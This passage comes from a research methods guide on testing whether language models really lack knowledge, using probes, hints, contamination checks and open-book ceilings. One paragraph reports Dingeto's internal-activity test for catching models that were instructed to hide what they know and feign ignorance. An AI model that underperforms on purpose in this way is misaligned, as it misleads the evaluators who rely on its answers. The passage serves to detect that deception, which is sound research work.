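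To measure knowledge, they paired each right answer with each wrong one and counted how often the right one scored higher. The probe's scores revealed, on average, 40% more knowledge than the best measure based on the models' output probabilities. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate, although the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts. For instance, when they asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, it strongly favoured BMW, which makes an engine called the B58, but the probe ranked the right answer, Volvo Buses, first.

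The baseline should use the same question format as the experiment, because a model may recognise an answer it can't produce. An experimenter who used open-ended questions for the baseline and two-option questions for the experiment could easily miss this hidden knowledge. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found this gap between recognising and producing answers in reversed questions. Models had more trouble naming the band that played its first gig at a certain club than naming the club where the band played it, but choosing the band from a list was no harder than choosing the club.

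A small hint is sometimes enough for a model to correct a wrong answer. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them finish it. On English questions whose answers were longer than one token, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. The share was between 40 and 50% for every model except the three least accurate, which have one billion parameters or fewer. Random first tokens made the models less accurate, so the gain didn't come simply from starting the answer for them.

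Giving a model the correct first token as a hint also narrows the possible answers, so a corrected error doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact. But Sok and colleagues report that the models could solve most of those questions by reasoning, without the hint.

Extra thinking can have a similar effect. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with answering immediately, this raised the model's accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of factual questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Recalling related facts helped more, even after the researchers removed statements that gave the answer away. A reader that thinks longer after the advice than at baseline may therefore improve without learning anything from the advice, so the experimenter should allow the same amount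 of thinking in both tests.

Dingeto offers a more direct test for a capable model that is pretending not to know. The test uses questions the model openly answers correctly, and averages the difference between its internal activity on the right option and on the wrong ones. This average gives a direction. On a new question, the option whose activity lies furthest in that direction is the one the model appears to recognise. When Dingeto instructed eight models to hide what they knew, the test picked the right answer 70 to 87% of the time. On questions the models didn't know, it did so 28 to 40% of the time, where chance was 25%.

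After unlearning removed the knowledge, recognition fell to about the level for questions whose answers the model did not know. Dingeto notes that further training might still restore the knowledge. An experimenter could use this test on a capable reader whose persona prompt says it has never studied metals. If the reader scores 50% but its internal activity usually indicates the right option, it is feigning ignorance. The test requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most proprietary models.

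Probes can also find patterns that aren't knowledge. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that when models write their own answers, a simple classifier using ten features of the visible text matches or beats probes of their internal activity. The experimenter should therefore compare any probe with a classifier that uses only the text. She may not need to rule out recognition, because a fact that the participant never uses, even after a hint, won't affect her results.

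### Has the model seen the test itself?

If the experimenter takes questions from a published test, the model may have memorised them in training, which researchers call contamination. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a model might have seen the exact question, a paraphrase, the document it was based on or a discussion of the test, and that each inflates scores in a different way. Searching the training text for matching phrases misses paraphrases, and developers rarely publish that text.

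Several methods need only the model:

- Paraphrasing. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares accuracy on the original wording with accuracy on a paraphrase. A drop suggests that the model memorised the wording.
- Filling gaps. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) hides part of a test item and asks the model to restore it.
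- Shuffling. A model that finds the questions more probable in their published order than in shuffled orders has probably seen the file. According to *Excess Separability*, this misses questions that reached the model one at a time.
- Adding context. CoDeC, the method used in *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026), measures whether other items from the same test make an item more or less probable. Examples usually help a model predict new items, so a test on which they often hurt is suspect.

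The last two methods need the probabilities a model gives to text. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evidence that other detectors based on such probabilities often work poorly on modern models, and that small changes in wording can change their results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that no single method detects every kind of contamination, so researchers who find no contamination should report which method they used and what access they had.

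These methods detect memorised questions, but the hundred-question experiment requires a reader that doesn't know the answers. A newly written question will pass every test for memorisation even if the model already knows the answer, as it did with the questions Aher and colleagues wrote themselves. Suppose a reader scores 80% on the original two-option questions and 70% on paraphrases of them. The drop suggests that it memorised some of the wording, but correcting the paraphrase score for guessing still gives k = 0.40.

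### Can the participant use the answer when it has it?

A participant that can't understand the questions will also score about 50%. To rule this out, the experimenter needs to measure the participant's accuracy when it receives a text containing the answer, which is called the open-book ceiling. Khan and colleagues measured this ceiling using judges who read the whole story.

If her reader's score rises from 53% to 91% when it gets a page that states the relevant facts, it can read the questions and use what it's told. She can also use 91% as the ceiling when she measures the effect of advice, so advice that raises the score to 72% achieves half of the possible 38-point gain.

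The page should contain the evidence without naming the option to choose. Hu and Qu's models abandoned 66.5% of their right answers after reading six lines that stated a wrong answer without attributing it to anyone or giving reasons. When the lines stated the right answer, the models corrected 63.1% of their errors. A reader could therefore reach a high ceiling by repeating the stated answer, without understanding anything. If the advice will contain a four-step argument, the experimenter should also test whether the reader can follow a four-step argument when every premise is true.

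Small models can fail to answer a question even when they are given the answer. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) gave models Wikipedia passages that contained the answer to each question. The Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it had previously missed, and it gave wrong answers to 41.6% of those it had previously got right. The most common failure was an answer unrelated to the passage.

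These figures probably make the models look worse than they are. Pandey chose each passage because it contained the words of the answer, so a passage could include the right year but nothing about the event asked about. The scoring also required an exact match, and accepting wordy or partial answers would have raised the 14.6% to about 21%. Pandey also sorted the questions into known and unknown based on a single run, so some of the changes may have nothing to do with the passages. A second run without the passages would have shown how many.

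### Small and large models, with and without the source

The clearest check is to measure both the baseline and the ceiling for a small and a large model. Each model answers the same 200 questions twice, in separate conversations, once without the source text and once with it. The table shows six possible results, as percentages.

| Small, no source | Small, with source | Large, no source | Large, with source | Likely explanation |
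|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 92 | 95 | 98 | The small model lacked the answers and can use them |
| 78 | 95 | 95 | 98 | The small model already knew many of the answers |
| 53 | 58 | 95 | 98 | The small model can't use the source, or the source is poor |
| 53 | 58 | 52 | 97 | The small model can't use the source |
| 53 | 92 | 52 | 97 | Both models lacked the answers and can use them |
| 53 | 58 | 52 | 57 | The source is poor, or the questions are too hard for both |

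The small model scores 53% without the source in five of the six rows, so an experimenter can't tell from that score alone whether the model doesn't know the answers or can't do the task. A large rise with the source suggests that it didn't know the answers. If its score stays flat when the large model's results show that the source works, that suggests it can't do the task. With 200 questions, a rise from 53% to 58% could easily be chance.

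In the third row, the large model's results can't show that the source works, because the model already knew the answers. The experimenter can test whether the source works by running the same design on invented facts, which would give results matching one of the last three rows. If they match the fifth, both models are ignorant and capable participants, and the large one will probably follow the advice better.

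Pandey's results show why the large model is needed. When we combine the known and unknown questions, overall scores rose with the passages from 9.0% to 13.0% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 13.6% to 18.5% for the one with three billion, and from 18.5% to 22.7% for the one with seven billion. These small gains suggest incompetence, but Pandey didn't test a large model on the same passages. If a large model had also failed on the questions it didn't know, the passages would have been the more likely cause.
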